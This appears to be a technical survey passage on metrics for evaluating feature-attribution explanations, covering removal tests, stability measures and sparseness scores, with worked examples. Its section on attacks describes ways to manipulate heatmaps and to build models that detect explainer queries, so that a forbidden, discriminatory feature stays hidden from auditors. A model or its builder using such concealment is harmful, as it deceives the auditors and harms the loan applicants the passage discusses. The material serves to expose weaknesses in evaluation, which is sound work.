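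Two rankings can agree because they share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found such a bias by blurring heatmaps before testing them. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, though some of the differences were small.

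These improvements alone do not prove the tests wrong, because blurring may remove noise and so rank the pixels more usefully. A comparison of two random masks is more convincing, since neither contains any information about the model. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random and retraining left an accuracy of 71%, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left 28%. So ROAR gives better scores to compact holes whatever the model does. Wang and Wang found that, without retraining, isolated holes did more damage. Retraining therefore seems to have replaced a bias towards scattered heatmaps with a bias towards compact ones. The new bias may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tend to remove whole objects.

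Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution with no information about the model can score better on ROAR than one that has it. In their example, the input is two coin flips and the label is the first flip. An explainer that always ranks the first flip highest gets the best possible ROAR score, even for a model that uses the second. Like the explainer behind B, it returns the same answer for every model. It does well because ROAR measures where the data contain information about the label, which need not be the information the model uses.

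### Training the model to expect missing features

During training, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text, in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words remain, with the same label as the full text. Inputs with missing words then resemble the training data, so a researcher can score individual explanations, which ROAR cannot do because it needs explanations for a whole dataset. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no loss on 16 datasets with a similar method for the language model RoBERTa, and uses a statistical test to check that masked inputs are no longer out-of-distribution.

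This works for a developer willing to deploy the specially trained model, because the metric then tests the same model that people use. It does not help an auditor who has to assess a model that someone else has already trained. Hase and colleagues also do not claim that their training removes every influence of the random starting weights.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) propose a method that works on existing models. They fine-tune a copy of the model (train it a little further) on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. Because the choice is random, which parts are missing reveals nothing about the class, and the same copy can be used to test every explainer. To score an explainer, they remove a random sample of its top features and measure how much the copy's accuracy falls. They never remove more than they did in fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning removed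 at most 100 of 1,000 pixels, a test that would otherwise remove half of an explainer's top 400 pixels removes 100 instead of 200.

F-Fidelity was tested on a set of explainers whose correct ranking was known, made by adding increasing amounts of random noise to one explainer's output. The noisier versions should score worse. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. A standard removal metric sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth.

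This is good evidence that F-Fidelity detects noise, but two explainers usually differ in more systematic ways, and the test does not show that the metric can rank explainers that differ in those ways. The limit on removal also controls how many features are missing but not how they are arranged. An explainer's top pixels may lie close together, while the pixels removed during fine-tuning were scattered. Wang and Wang, as well as Song and colleagues, found that arrangement has a large effect. Finally, F-Fidelity scores the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. Hase and colleagues objected to an earlier method that used a separate evaluation model, because such a model may not behave like the one that does the task. The same objection applies to F-Fidelity, although a copy that starts from the original's weights is probably closer to it.

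### Planting the right answer

Another approach is to build a dataset for which the right explanation is known, as Hooker and colleagues did to check ROAR. Only four of their 16 features carried information about the label, and all 16 contained shared noise much larger than the signal. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 uninformative features on top. Without retraining, removing these features soon lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look accurate. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone and the informative features began to be removed. They count this as a success for ROAR.

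However, a feature can be uninformative about the label and still matter to the model. Suppose there are two features, x1 = z/10 + η and x2 = η, where the label depends on z and η is noise. On its own, x2 is useless for predicting the label, but the best linear model is x1 − x2, which cancels the noise, and removing x2 ruins it. The 16-feature data have the same structure, so a linear model fitted to them will generally use the 12 uninformative features to cancel the noise. In that case, the test without retraining correctly showed that the model relied on them. Accuracy survived with retraining because a new model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. The planted ranking was correct for the data but did not describe what the original model had learned.

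The same doubt affects any benchmark that plants a rule in the data and lets a network learn it. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) scores explainers on how well they recover known component functions. Its own method scores 0.989, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and 0.922 for integrated gradients. If the network learned the functions only approximately, an explainer that described the network perfectly would get a lower score. The score may also favour the paper's own method because it is designed to recover such functions, whereas the Shapley value is a single number per feature.

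Setting a model's weights by hand removes doubt about which features it uses, but the model must be much simpler. Wang and Wang altered a linear classifier of handwritten digits so that one corner pixel adds the same large amount to every digit's score. That pixel therefore contributes most to each score, but removing it lowers all ten scores equally, so the classifier still chooses the same digit. Metrics based on accuracy, such as ROAR and F-Fidelity, would show no effect. Wang and Wang argue for recording the score instead, since a pixel can matter to several classes at once.

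If a deep network was trained on pictures with a planted shortcut, such as a tag on many of the horse pictures, a researcher can first check that the network learned the shortcut by adding the tag to some pictures and removing it from others, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. These edits are much less strange than greying out thousands of pixels, because the training pictures include horses without tags. The check shows that the network uses the tag, but the network may use other features too. The check can therefore expose an explainer that misses the tag, but not one that wrongly marks the horse as well.

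### The impossibility theorems

Even a perfect test of an attribution would not help a reader who needs information the attribution does not contain. Suppose 12x1 − 9x1² replaces 3x1 in the running example. Both expressions equal 0 at x1 = 0 and 3 at x1 = 1, so the Shapley values and integrated gradients are still (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5), and every removal metric with a zero baseline gives the same scores. But raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 increases the original model's output by 0.3 and lowers the new model's output by 0.69. A loan applicant who takes the 3 as advice to raise x1 would be right only for the original model.

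*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as the Shapley value and integrated gradients. Linear means, roughly, that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. If the model could be any function from a sufficiently flexible family, as with neural networks, using such a method to infer how the model behaves near the input can be no better than guessing. This affects people who want to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, whether the model depends on a feature it should ignore, or what an applicant should change to get a loan.

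These attributions can still be useful despite the theorems. A reader who knows that the output changes almost linearly between the baseline and the input can take the attribution of 3 literally. The theorems do not cover the plain gradient because it is not complete. For the altered model, it correctly gives −6 for x1, but this value is a guide only to the effect of very small changes.

One can still state the question precisely and test it directly on the model. Running the model once with x1 = 1.1 shows whether raising x1 to that value would help the applicant. Questions about many features or large changes take more evaluations, and the altered applications have to be realistic, or the problem of strange inputs returns.

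## Robustness under small changes to the input

People usually apply an explanation to similar inputs as well as the one it came from. A loan applicant who learns that existing debts counted most will assume that this would still be true if the debts were a few dollars lower. Subhash and colleagues warn that wrongly applying an explanation to a slightly different input can lead to a wrong decision. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) treat stability as part of what makes an explanation valid. They argue that an explanation must stay roughly constant near the input for people to use it in place of the model to predict its outputs for similar inputs.

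This argument suits some explanations better than others. "Each extra unit of x1 adds 3" describes a neighbourhood of inputs, so it fails if the number is different at a nearby input. But "x1 contributed 3 to this output" can be true even if x1 contributes a different amount at nearby inputs, because it describes only one input.

### Measuring how far an explanation moves

The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input:

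L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over inputs x′ within a distance ε of x

Here φ(x) is the attribution for input x, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Small continuous changes make no sense for categorical data such as criminal records, so for such data they take the maximum over nearby examples in the test set instead.

Yeh and colleagues leave out the division:

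max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Their reason is that many networks are built from flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and the gradient jumps wherever an input crosses an edge. For two inputs on either side of an edge, the ratio grows without limit as they approach each other, while the jump itself stays finite. Bhatt and colleagues replace the maximum with a mean, so that a few isolated points do not decide the score:

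average sensitivity = E ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over random inputs x′ near x

In the running example, moving x3 from 1 to 1.1 changes explanation A from (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) to (3, 2, 0.55, 0.55). This change has length 0.071, which is 0.71 times the change in the input. Moving x1 from 1 to 1.1 raises the first entry from 3 to 3.3, a change 3 times as large as the change in the input, and no input change of the same size has a larger effect. So A has a local Lipschitz estimate of 3 and, for r = 0.1, a max-sensitivity of 0.3. If the random change raises one feature by 0.1, A's average sensitivity is 0.16. Explanation B never changes, so it scores 0, the best possible value, on all three measures.

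None of the change in A is an error, because the model's output rises from 6 to 6.3 when x1 rises to 1.1, and the contribution of x1 rises with it. A reader who only wants the order of the features would see no change. The score also depends on the type of explanation. For the linear model 3x1 + 2x2, the gradient is (3, 2) everywhere and scores 0, while the Shapley values, which are 3x1 and 2x2, score 3, even though both describe the model perfectly. Multiplying A by ten also makes it look ten times as unstable. To prevent this, Yeh and colleagues rescale every attribution to length 1 before comparing them.

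B's perfect score follows from the definitions. As Yeh and colleagues point out, a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity, so evaluating by robustness alone favors an explainer that ignores its input.

The same problem may affect real explainers. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, scored seven gradient-based explainers on five image networks. Guided backpropagation was the most stable on three of the four networks they could run it on, by both the average and the maximum. But its heatmaps also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, so its stability may come partly from following the edges in the picture, which small changes to the input leave in place.

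The same results show that the ranking of methods can depend on whether one measures maximum or average sensitivity. On four of the five networks, VarGrad's explanations changed less than SmoothGrad's on average but more in the worst case. On VGG16, for example, VarGrad had an average sensitivity of 0.599 and a max-sensitivity of 0.949, compared with 0.784 and 0.913 for SmoothGrad. The worst case matters more if the concern is deliberate manipulation, and the average if it is ordinary measurement noise.

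A maximum is also hard to compute. Yeh and colleagues try 50 random nearby inputs, which can easily miss the worst one, so their estimate may be too low but never too high. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use an optimiser that uses earlier trials to choose each new input. They allow it 200 evaluations for most explainers, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. They found explainers that only query the model, such as LIME, less stable than gradient-based ones, even though the shorter search favoured LIME and SHAP.

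### Taking the model's behaviour into account

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these measures assume the model treats nearby inputs alike. They trained a small network on two-dimensional data and found neighbouring points that it put in the same class but represented very differently inside. An explanation should differ between such points, they argue, because the model's behaviour does. Their relative stability measures share one form:

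relative stability = max [ ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(D, ε) ]

The division by φ(x) works entry by entry and gives a proportional change. The outer maximum runs over nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a high value means an unstable explanation. The three versions differ in D:

- For relative input stability, D is the proportional change in the input, ‖(x − x′) / x‖.
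- For relative representation stability, D is the proportional change in the network's internal representation, such as the activations of a hidden layer.
- For relative output stability, D is the change in the logits, the scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities.

When x3 moves to 1.1, two of A's entries rise by 10%, so the numerator is 0.141. One input feature changes by 10% and the output changes by 0.1, so the input and output versions of the ratio are both 1.41. The formula is undefined for B because it divides by the zeros in (5, 1, 0, 0). Adding a small constant to the denominator fixes this, and B then scores 0 again. Even when no entry is exactly zero, a negligible change in an entry close to zero can dominate the score because of the division.

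Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explainers, including random scores as a control, on three datasets about credit, bail and income. They used 100 people from each dataset and 50 slightly altered copies of each person. No explainer was completely stable, and SmoothGrad was the most stable relative to the representation and the output. They report that explainers look more stable relative to the input than to the representation or output, but this comparison means little because changes in the three are measured in different units.

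Dividing by the output change can give a correct explanation a bad score. Take f(x) = x1 + x2 + max(x1, x2). Its gradient is (1, 2) at (1, 1.01) and (2, 1) at (1.01, 1). The output is 3.02 at both points, so the denominator shrinks to ε and the score becomes very large, even though both gradients are correct. The representation version is meant for cases like this, where the model computes the same output in a different way, but it needs access to the network's internals, and the result depends on which layer the researcher picks.

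A test can also avoid penalizing justified changes by restricting which features vary. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a definition under which an explanation is stable if it changes little when unimportant features vary slightly. A's response to x1 would then not count against A. But a tester must first know which features are unimportant, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

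### Attacks on explanations

Small changes can be deliberate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the slight alteration to a photograph of a dog that would most change its gradient heatmap. The altered photograph looks like the original, and the classifier's probability for "bull mastiff" fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two heatmaps are very different.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou turned such searches into targeted attacks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019). As Subhash and colleagues describe it, the attacker alters the image step by step, keeping the change too small to see and the predicted label the same. The attack can aim to lower the total attribution of the k pixels that originally ranked highest, raise the attribution of a region the attacker has chosen, or move the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. In a medical image,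 this could draw a doctor's attention away from a tumour while the displayed diagnosis stays correct.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), let the attacker choose the entire heatmap. They look for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖φ(x′) − target‖² + λ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term makes the heatmap resemble an arbitrary target image, the second keeps the output unchanged, and λ sets the balance between them. The paper attributes the attack's success to curvature. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface curves sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output. The paper therefore proposes replacing the network's sharp-edged activation functions with smooth ones, which reduces the curvature.

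The running example has little curvature, so it is hard to attack. An attacker who can move the input by at most 0.1 can lower the combined attribution of x1 and x2 in explanation A from 5 to 4.64, but both still rank far above x3 and x4.

After a successful attack, a gradient heatmap is still correct for the altered image. The attack shows that readers are wrong to assume that the gradient at one point gives the reasons for the output.

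Other attacks change the model instead of the input. Heo and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a network so that its heatmap for one class resembled the original network's heatmap for a different class. *How Can We Fool LIME and SHAP?* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on two explainers that query the model on artificially altered inputs. A dishonest owner can build a model that detects such inputs and applies a harmless rule to them, but applies a discriminatory rule to real people.

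A small example shows how a model can completely hide its use of a feature from Shapley values. Suppose no real applicant has a zero in any feature, and x4 is a feature the lender must not use. The lender's model returns 10·x4 if every feature is non-zero and 10·x1 otherwise, so its output for every real applicant depends only on x4. But computing Shapley values with a zero baseline means setting features to zero, which makes the model return 10·x1, and the resulting values at (1, 1, 1, 1) are (10, 0, 0, 0). A stability test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the local Lipschitz estimate is 8.7, which is slightly lower, and so better, than the 10 for a model that always returns 10·x1. Removal metrics have the same weakness, since they also query the model on unrealistic inputs.

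### Adding a constant to every input

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues proposed a different test. They added the same constant to every input and adjusted the network so that its outputs stayed the same. Since the outputs didn't change, they expected the explanations not to change either, but several kinds of heatmap did.

Adding 1 to every feature of the running example changes the input to (2, 2, 2, 2), and the model adjusted for this shift is 3(x1 − 1) + 2(x2 − 1) + (x3 − 1)(x4 − 1), which still outputs 6. The gradient passes the test because it is (3, 2, 1, 1) before and after. The Shapley values with a zero baseline change from (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) to (6, 4, 0, 0), and integrated gradients gives the same numbers, so both fail.

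The new values are correct for a different reference point, although Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, count such results as failures of robustness. Zero in the new units corresponds to −1 in the old ones, so the explainer compares the input with a different baseline. Moving the baseline from 0 to 1 along with the data restores (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5). Chen and colleagues' example of an attribution that depended on whether the data coded "male" as 0 or 1 has the same cause. The test is still useful in practice because developers often rescale images before training, and a baseline of zero may then represent grey instead of black without anyone intending it.

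### When a faithful explanation has to change

Suppose a lender's model adds a large penalty once debts exceed 40% of income. Two applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% are nearly identical, but a faithful explanation has to cite the penalty only for the second. An explainer that gave both the same explanation would be stable but wrong about at least one of them. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on standard tabular datasets, the models were random forests, whose outputs also change in steps, so part of the instability they measured may come from the models.

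Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation used for debugging should include unstable influences, such as background noise that affects some images and not others, because the developer wants to trace the output back to everything that produced it. When the goal is to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models, they think the explanation should leave such influences out, and perhaps be more robust than the model itself. But leaving out something the model used makes the explanation less faithful, so anyone who adopts this second standard should tell the reader.

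Often, though, the explanation changes much faster than the model, and then instability is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Yeh and colleagues prove that in this case infidelity must be large at some nearby point. If applying the same perturbation to two neighbouring inputs always changes the model's output by almost the same amount, but their explanations predict very different changes, at least one explanation must be wrong.

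One example is a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient keeps switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant. At (20, 12.1) the output is almost the same, 16.1, but the gradient is (0, 1). Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output to 18, so b is relevant at the first point too. Averaging the gradient over a wide area, as SmoothGrad does, gives about (0.5, 0.5) at both points. This average is stable and correctly predicts that increasing b by 4 raises the output by 2.

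On images of handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient lowered max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Attributions are scaled to length 1, so these sensitivities correspond to the explanation turning by about 51 degrees before smoothing and 13 degrees after. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved the gradient explanation's sensitivity, from 1.16 to 0.59, but improved faithfulness much less, with infidelity falling only from 0.25 to 0.24. With wider smoothing on the digits, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. An explanation averaged over a large enough region no longer depends much on the input.

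For the two-feature function, smoothing made the explanation better for large changes but worse for small ones. Raising a by 0.05 from (20, 11.9) raises the output by 0.05, as the raw gradient correctly predicts. The smoothed explanation predicts half of that, and it wrongly predicts the same effect from raising b by 0.05. The infidelity test on handwritten digits replaced the whole image with a noisy black one, a large change of the kind where smoothing should help most.

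*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) bounds the instability that remains. It proves that the local Lipschitz estimate of SmoothGrad is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the added noise. The bound covers only stability, and it keeps tightening as noise increases, even after faithfulness has begun to suffer.

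Tan and Tian examine the trade-off between stability and faithfulness in *Robust Explanation for Free or at the Cost of Faithfulness* (2023). According to Subhash and colleagues, Tan and Tian proved that robust models produce more robust explanations than non-robust ones. A developer can therefore get stable explanations by making the model smoother, without distorting the explanations. If the model is erratic, extra stability has to come from the explainer, which makes the explanations less faithful. This is compatible with the results of Yeh and colleagues, since smoothing explanations can first remove instability that the explainer added and only later hide instability in the model.

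In an experiment by Yeh and colleagues, making the model smoother made its gradient explanation more robust. They compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. The explanation's sensitivity was 2.32 for the ordinary classifier and 0.21 for the resistant one, and its infidelity was 2.42 for the ordinary classifier and 0.36 for the resistant one. The difference in infidelity is harder to interpret, because infidelity is the squared error in predicting how the model's output changes, and it can be lower just because the output changes less.

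Subhash and colleagues conclude that one should maximise robustness subject to a constraint on faithfulness. This rules out B, which fails the constraint however stable it is. It also means that a robustness score alone cannot rank two explainers.

### Repeated runs of the same explainer

LIME, SmoothGrad and most estimators of the Shapley value rely on random samples, so a second run on the same input gives slightly different numbers. Repeatability measures this variation between runs and is separate from robustness, which is about how the explanation responds to a different input. Integrated gradients, computed with a fixed number of steps, is perfectly repeatable, but its explanations can still change sharply from one input to the next.

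Suppose an explainer estimates A by adding the features in 100 random orders. The estimate for x3 is the share of orders in which x4 comes first, which varies like the share of heads in 100 coin flips. Two runs on the same input will typically differ by about 0.1, while moving x3 to 1.1 changes the exact Shapley values by only 0.071. With 10,000 orders, the difference between runs shrinks to about 0.01.

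This noise can ruin a measurement of input robustness. If x3 moves by only 0.001, the explanations still differ by about 0.1 because of the sampling, and the local Lipschitz ratio comes out near 100 instead of 0.71. Using the same random orders for both inputs removes most of the problem. But users will still see the variation between runs, so a tester should measure it separately by explaining the same input several times.

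Using more samples makes explanations more repeatable but does not necessarily improve them in other ways. The number of samples is one of several settings, and Subhash and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2020), who found that heatmaps depend heavily on such settings. Two analysts who choose different settings could therefore get different explanations, even if each analyst's results are perfectly repeatable.

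### Requiring different explanations for different cases

B passes every stability test because these tests only penalise change. Schuster and Boge also require a robust explainer to distinguish between cases, where a case is an input together with its output. It must give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases. B meets the first condition but fails the second, since it returns (5, 1, 0, 0) whether the output is 6 or 600. They also want explainers with the same goal to agree, so that a result is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

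Their proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and how similar is similar enough depends on the context. The second condition also needs exceptions, because the gradient of a linear model would fail it despite being correctly the same everywhere. Schuster and Boge foresee such cases and allow the condition to hold only with high probability, or not at all in regions where an exception is known. But identifying an exception requires some knowledge of how the model works.

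Agreement between explainers is also a doubtful requirement. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, for instance, disagree even on min(x1, x2), although both divide the same output among the same features relative to the same baseline. If these two methods are considered to have different goals, few pairs of explainers would share one.

An explainer can satisfy even the stricter conditions on inputs without using the model. An edge detector can do this because it gives similar pictures for similar photographs and different pictures for different ones. Detecting the problem requires changing the network while keeping the photograph the same. Schuster and Boge's criterion also covers this case, since it requires distinct explanations for distinct models.

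## Complexity, measured as sparseness

An explanation can be faithful and stable but too long to use. A heatmap for a typical photograph contains about 50,000 numbers, and few loan applicants would work through a list of 200 factors. Complexity refers to this reading effort, but most complexity formulas measure only sparseness, the degree to which the attribution is concentrated on a few features.

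The effort needed to understand an explanation also depends on the reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore bounds complexity by the length of a two-part description. The first part describes how the model divides into components. The second describes what each component means, and its length depends on what the reader already knows. Sparseness formulas don't account for the reader, so an attribution gets the same score whether a credit analyst or a first-time applicant reads it.

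"Complexity" can also mean the amount of computation needed. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* uses the word this way, comparing classes of models by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about their predictions. This has little to do with how hard an explanation is to read. For example, computing exact Shapley values for 30 features takes about a billion evaluations of the model, but the result may have only three non-zero entries.

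### Measuring concentration

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the Gini index, which economists developed to measure inequality of wealth:

G = 1 − 2 Σ [ v(k) / V ] × [ (n − k + 0.5) / n ], summed over k = 1, …, n

Here v(1), …, v(n) are the absolute values of the attributions from smallest to largest, and V is their sum. Equal attributions give 0, and a higher value means a sparser explanation. Explanation A scores 0.375 and B scores 0.667. Chalasani and colleagues state that a single non-zero entry scores 1, but the formula gives 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four features and almost 1 for an image.

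Bhatt and colleagues use entropy instead. They divide each absolute attribution by the total to get a share p(i), and compute

complexity = − Σ p(i) ln p(i)

The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the attribution and ln n if all n features have equal shares, so lower values mean simpler explanations. A scores 1.13 and B scores 0.45, out of a maximum of 1.39. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would have the same score, which is 3.1 for A and 1.6 for B.

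A third option is to count the features whose normalised attribution exceeds a threshold. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that read documents, reports this count as a fraction of all features. Hurley and Rickard (2008) explain in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* that a threshold is needed because a plain count of non-zero entries treats a tiny value like a large one, so noise makes it useless. But the result depends on the threshold chosen. At 5% of the total, four of A's features and two of B's exceed the threshold, while at 10% two of each do.

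Explanation B is wrong about every feature but scores clearly better on both the Gini index and entropy. Neither formula involves the model, so the scores can't reflect these errors.

Both formulas also depend on how evenly the scores are spread, so they don't quite measure length. The attribution (3, 3, 0, 0) has two non-zero entries, like B, but it counts as more complex under both formulas, with an entropy of 0.69 and a Gini index of 0.5. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) defends this by arguing that people can process only so much at once, so even the top few scores should stand out from one another. That is plausible for someone looking for the main reason, but "these two factors mattered equally" is not obviously harder to read than "this one mattered five times as much as that one".

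### Models that use many features

Suppose a model adds up 100 features, each equal to 1. Its Shapley values are 100 ones, with a Gini index of 0 and an entropy of 4.61, the worst possible scores. Another explainer assigns 20 to each of five features and 0 to the rest. Its attributions also add up to the correct total, but their Gini index is 0.95 and their entropy is 1.61. Their infidelity, with one feature removed at a time, is 19, compared with 0 for the Shapley values. Bhatt and colleagues accept that their definition counts equal attributions as complex even when they are faithful.

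One can shorten an explanation honestly by giving the true values of the largest entries and stating how much is left out. For A, this gives 3 for x1 and 2 for x2, with a note that the other features add 1 in total. The shortened list, (3, 2, 0, 0), has an infidelity of 0.5, against 1.75 for B. But B has the lower entropy, at 0.45 against 0.67, so a developer who chose between the two lists by sparseness would pick the less faithful one. For the model with 100 equal features, a list of five true values covers only 5% of the output. Grouping related features may help, but otherwise the model has no short, faithful explanation of this kind.

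Sparseness can also conflict with robustness, because averaging explanations tends to make them more stable but can spread them over more features. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy, ln 2. They also tested an explainer that combines the Shapley values of similar data points. It was less sensitive than ordinary Shapley values on all three datasets, and its entropy was slightly lower on two of them. But on the third, hospital records, mean entropy rose from 2.33 to 2.61, a difference about as large as the spread they report around each figure.

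Bhatt and colleagues also propose ways to combine several explanations into one whose entropy is no higher than that of any original. For one image of a handwritten digit, the simplest original had an entropy of 3.69, equivalent to about 40 equally important pixels, and the combined explanation had an entropy of 3.21, equivalent to about 25. The procedure searches for low entropy without checking the result against the model, so its output needs a separate test of faithfulness.

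### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a measure that does use the model. It ranks the features by absolute attribution and finds how many of the top ones are enough to hold the prediction in place:

effective complexity = the smallest k for which E [ loss( f(x), f(x′) ) ] < ε

In the altered input x′, the top k features keep their real values and the rest are drawn at random. The researcher chooses the tolerance ε.

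For the running example, let each free feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the loss be the squared change in output. If only x1 is fixed, the expected loss is 4.25. Also fixing x2 lowers it to 0.75, and adding x3 lowers it to 0.5. Two features are therefore enough for a tolerance of 1. The table adds a third explanation, C = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5.4), which is very sparse but puts the features in the wrong order.

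| Explanation | Gini index (high is sparse) | Entropy (low is sparse) | Effective complexity (low is simple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 1.13 | 2 |
| B = (5, 1, 0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.45 | 2 |
| C = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5.4) | 0.667 | 0.43 | 4 |

By the Gini index, C is as simple as B, and by entropy it is slightly simpler. But a reader who trusts C's ranking has to fix all four features before the output settles, because C ranks the most important one last. To improve its effective complexity, an explainer therefore has to rank highly the features that determine the output, rather than just concentrate its attributions on a few features. This links effective complexity to faithfulness.

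The tie is partial, since only the ranking counts and B ranks the features correctly. Another of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's metrics, non-sensitivity, does separate A from B. It counts the features with zero attribution that the model depends on, plus those with non-zero attribution that the model ignores. A scores 0, and B scores 2 because of x3 and x4.

Effective complexity depends on the model as well as the explanation. With the same random values and tolerance, the model that adds up 100 features needs 99 of them fixed, however they are ranked. A high score may therefore mean that the explanation is bad or that the model uses many features. Comparing explainers on the same model and input avoids this ambiguity. The score also depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.6 instead of 1, A and B need three features. The random draws can also create unrealistic inputs, as in removal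 metrics.

### Training models with shorter explanations

A developer can train a model to rely on fewer features instead of shortening its explanations. Chalasani and colleagues used adversarial training, which alters each training example, within a small bound, to increase the model's error as much as possible. They prove that, in one-layer networks, this tends to shrink the weights of features only weakly related to the label. They also prove that, for these networks, adversarial training is equivalent to penalising unstable integrated-gradients explanations during training, so the same method can make explanations both sparse and stable.

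In the experiments, adversarial training raised the average Gini index by 0.17 for a spam filter and 0.08 for a classifier of small colour photographs, while reducing accuracy by less than 1% in each case. For a classifier of clothing images, the index rose by 0.06 and accuracy fell by 4.7%. Penalising large weights, a standard way to simplify a model, raised the index nearly as much for the spam filter (0.15) but very little for a handwritten-digit classifier (0.004, compared with 0.06 for adversarial training).

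*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) adds the Gini index of the model's attributions to the training objective. This pushes the model to rely on fewer features if the explainer is faithful. Otherwise, training may improve the Gini index without changing what the model relies on. Anyone who trains on a metric should therefore check the result with a different one.

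### Comparing scores across inputs

Hurley and Rickard test fifteen measures of sparseness against six criteria. Moving some weight from a large entry to a smaller one, or adding the same amount to every entry, should lower sparseness. Making one entry very large or appending zeros should raise it. Multiplying every entry by a constant or repeating the whole list should leave it unchanged. Only the Gini index meets all six, though they concede that the last criterion is debatable for some applications.

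The entropy used by Bhatt and colleagues fails two of these criteria, because appending zeros leaves it unchanged and repeating the list raises it. Both operations are common in practice. If a lender adds 96 fields that its model ignores, explanations A and B each gain 96 zeros. A's Gini index rises from 0.375 to 0.975 and B's from 0.667 to 0.987, so both look extremely sparse and the gap between them almost disappears. Their entropies stay at 1.13 and 0.45, which better matches the reader's situation, since the informative part of each list has not changed.

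Dividing features more finely has the opposite effect. If the four features are superpixels (image patches that an explainer scores as units), splitting each into 100 pixels that share its attribution equally leaves the heatmap and the Gini index of 0.375 unchanged, but raises the entropy from 1.13 to 5.73. Dividing the entropy by its maximum doesn't solve the problem, since the ratio still rises from 0.81 to 0.96. The same happens when a language model splits a word into several pieces.

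The way inputs are encoded can be enough to make an explanation look sparse. One of the datasets used by Chalasani and colleagues describes mushrooms by 22 categorical features, which become 120 inputs, one for each possible value. Only 22 of these inputs are non-zero for any one mushroom, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns zero attribution to the rest. Even if all 22 features mattered equally, the Gini index would be 0.82. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report improvements over an ordinary model on the same data instead of raw scores.

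*DocXEval* sums attributions within groups of features and scores the groups. This makes explanations easier to compare, but positive and negative attributions within a group can cancel, making the group look unimportant. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez doubt that any one metric can cover explanations expressed as pixels, superpixels and whole examples. They propose scoring the choice of features separately, by how much information the features keep about the original input and the model's output.

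They tried this on a decision tree that identifies the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from ten measurements of the writing. Replacing the exact measurements with a few ranges cut the information about the input from 8.80 to 0.92, but the information about the output only from 0.49 to 0.41. "Upper margin between these two values" is easier to understand than a precise number, and it applies to more pages. A sparseness formula would not measure this gain, because the number of features is the same.

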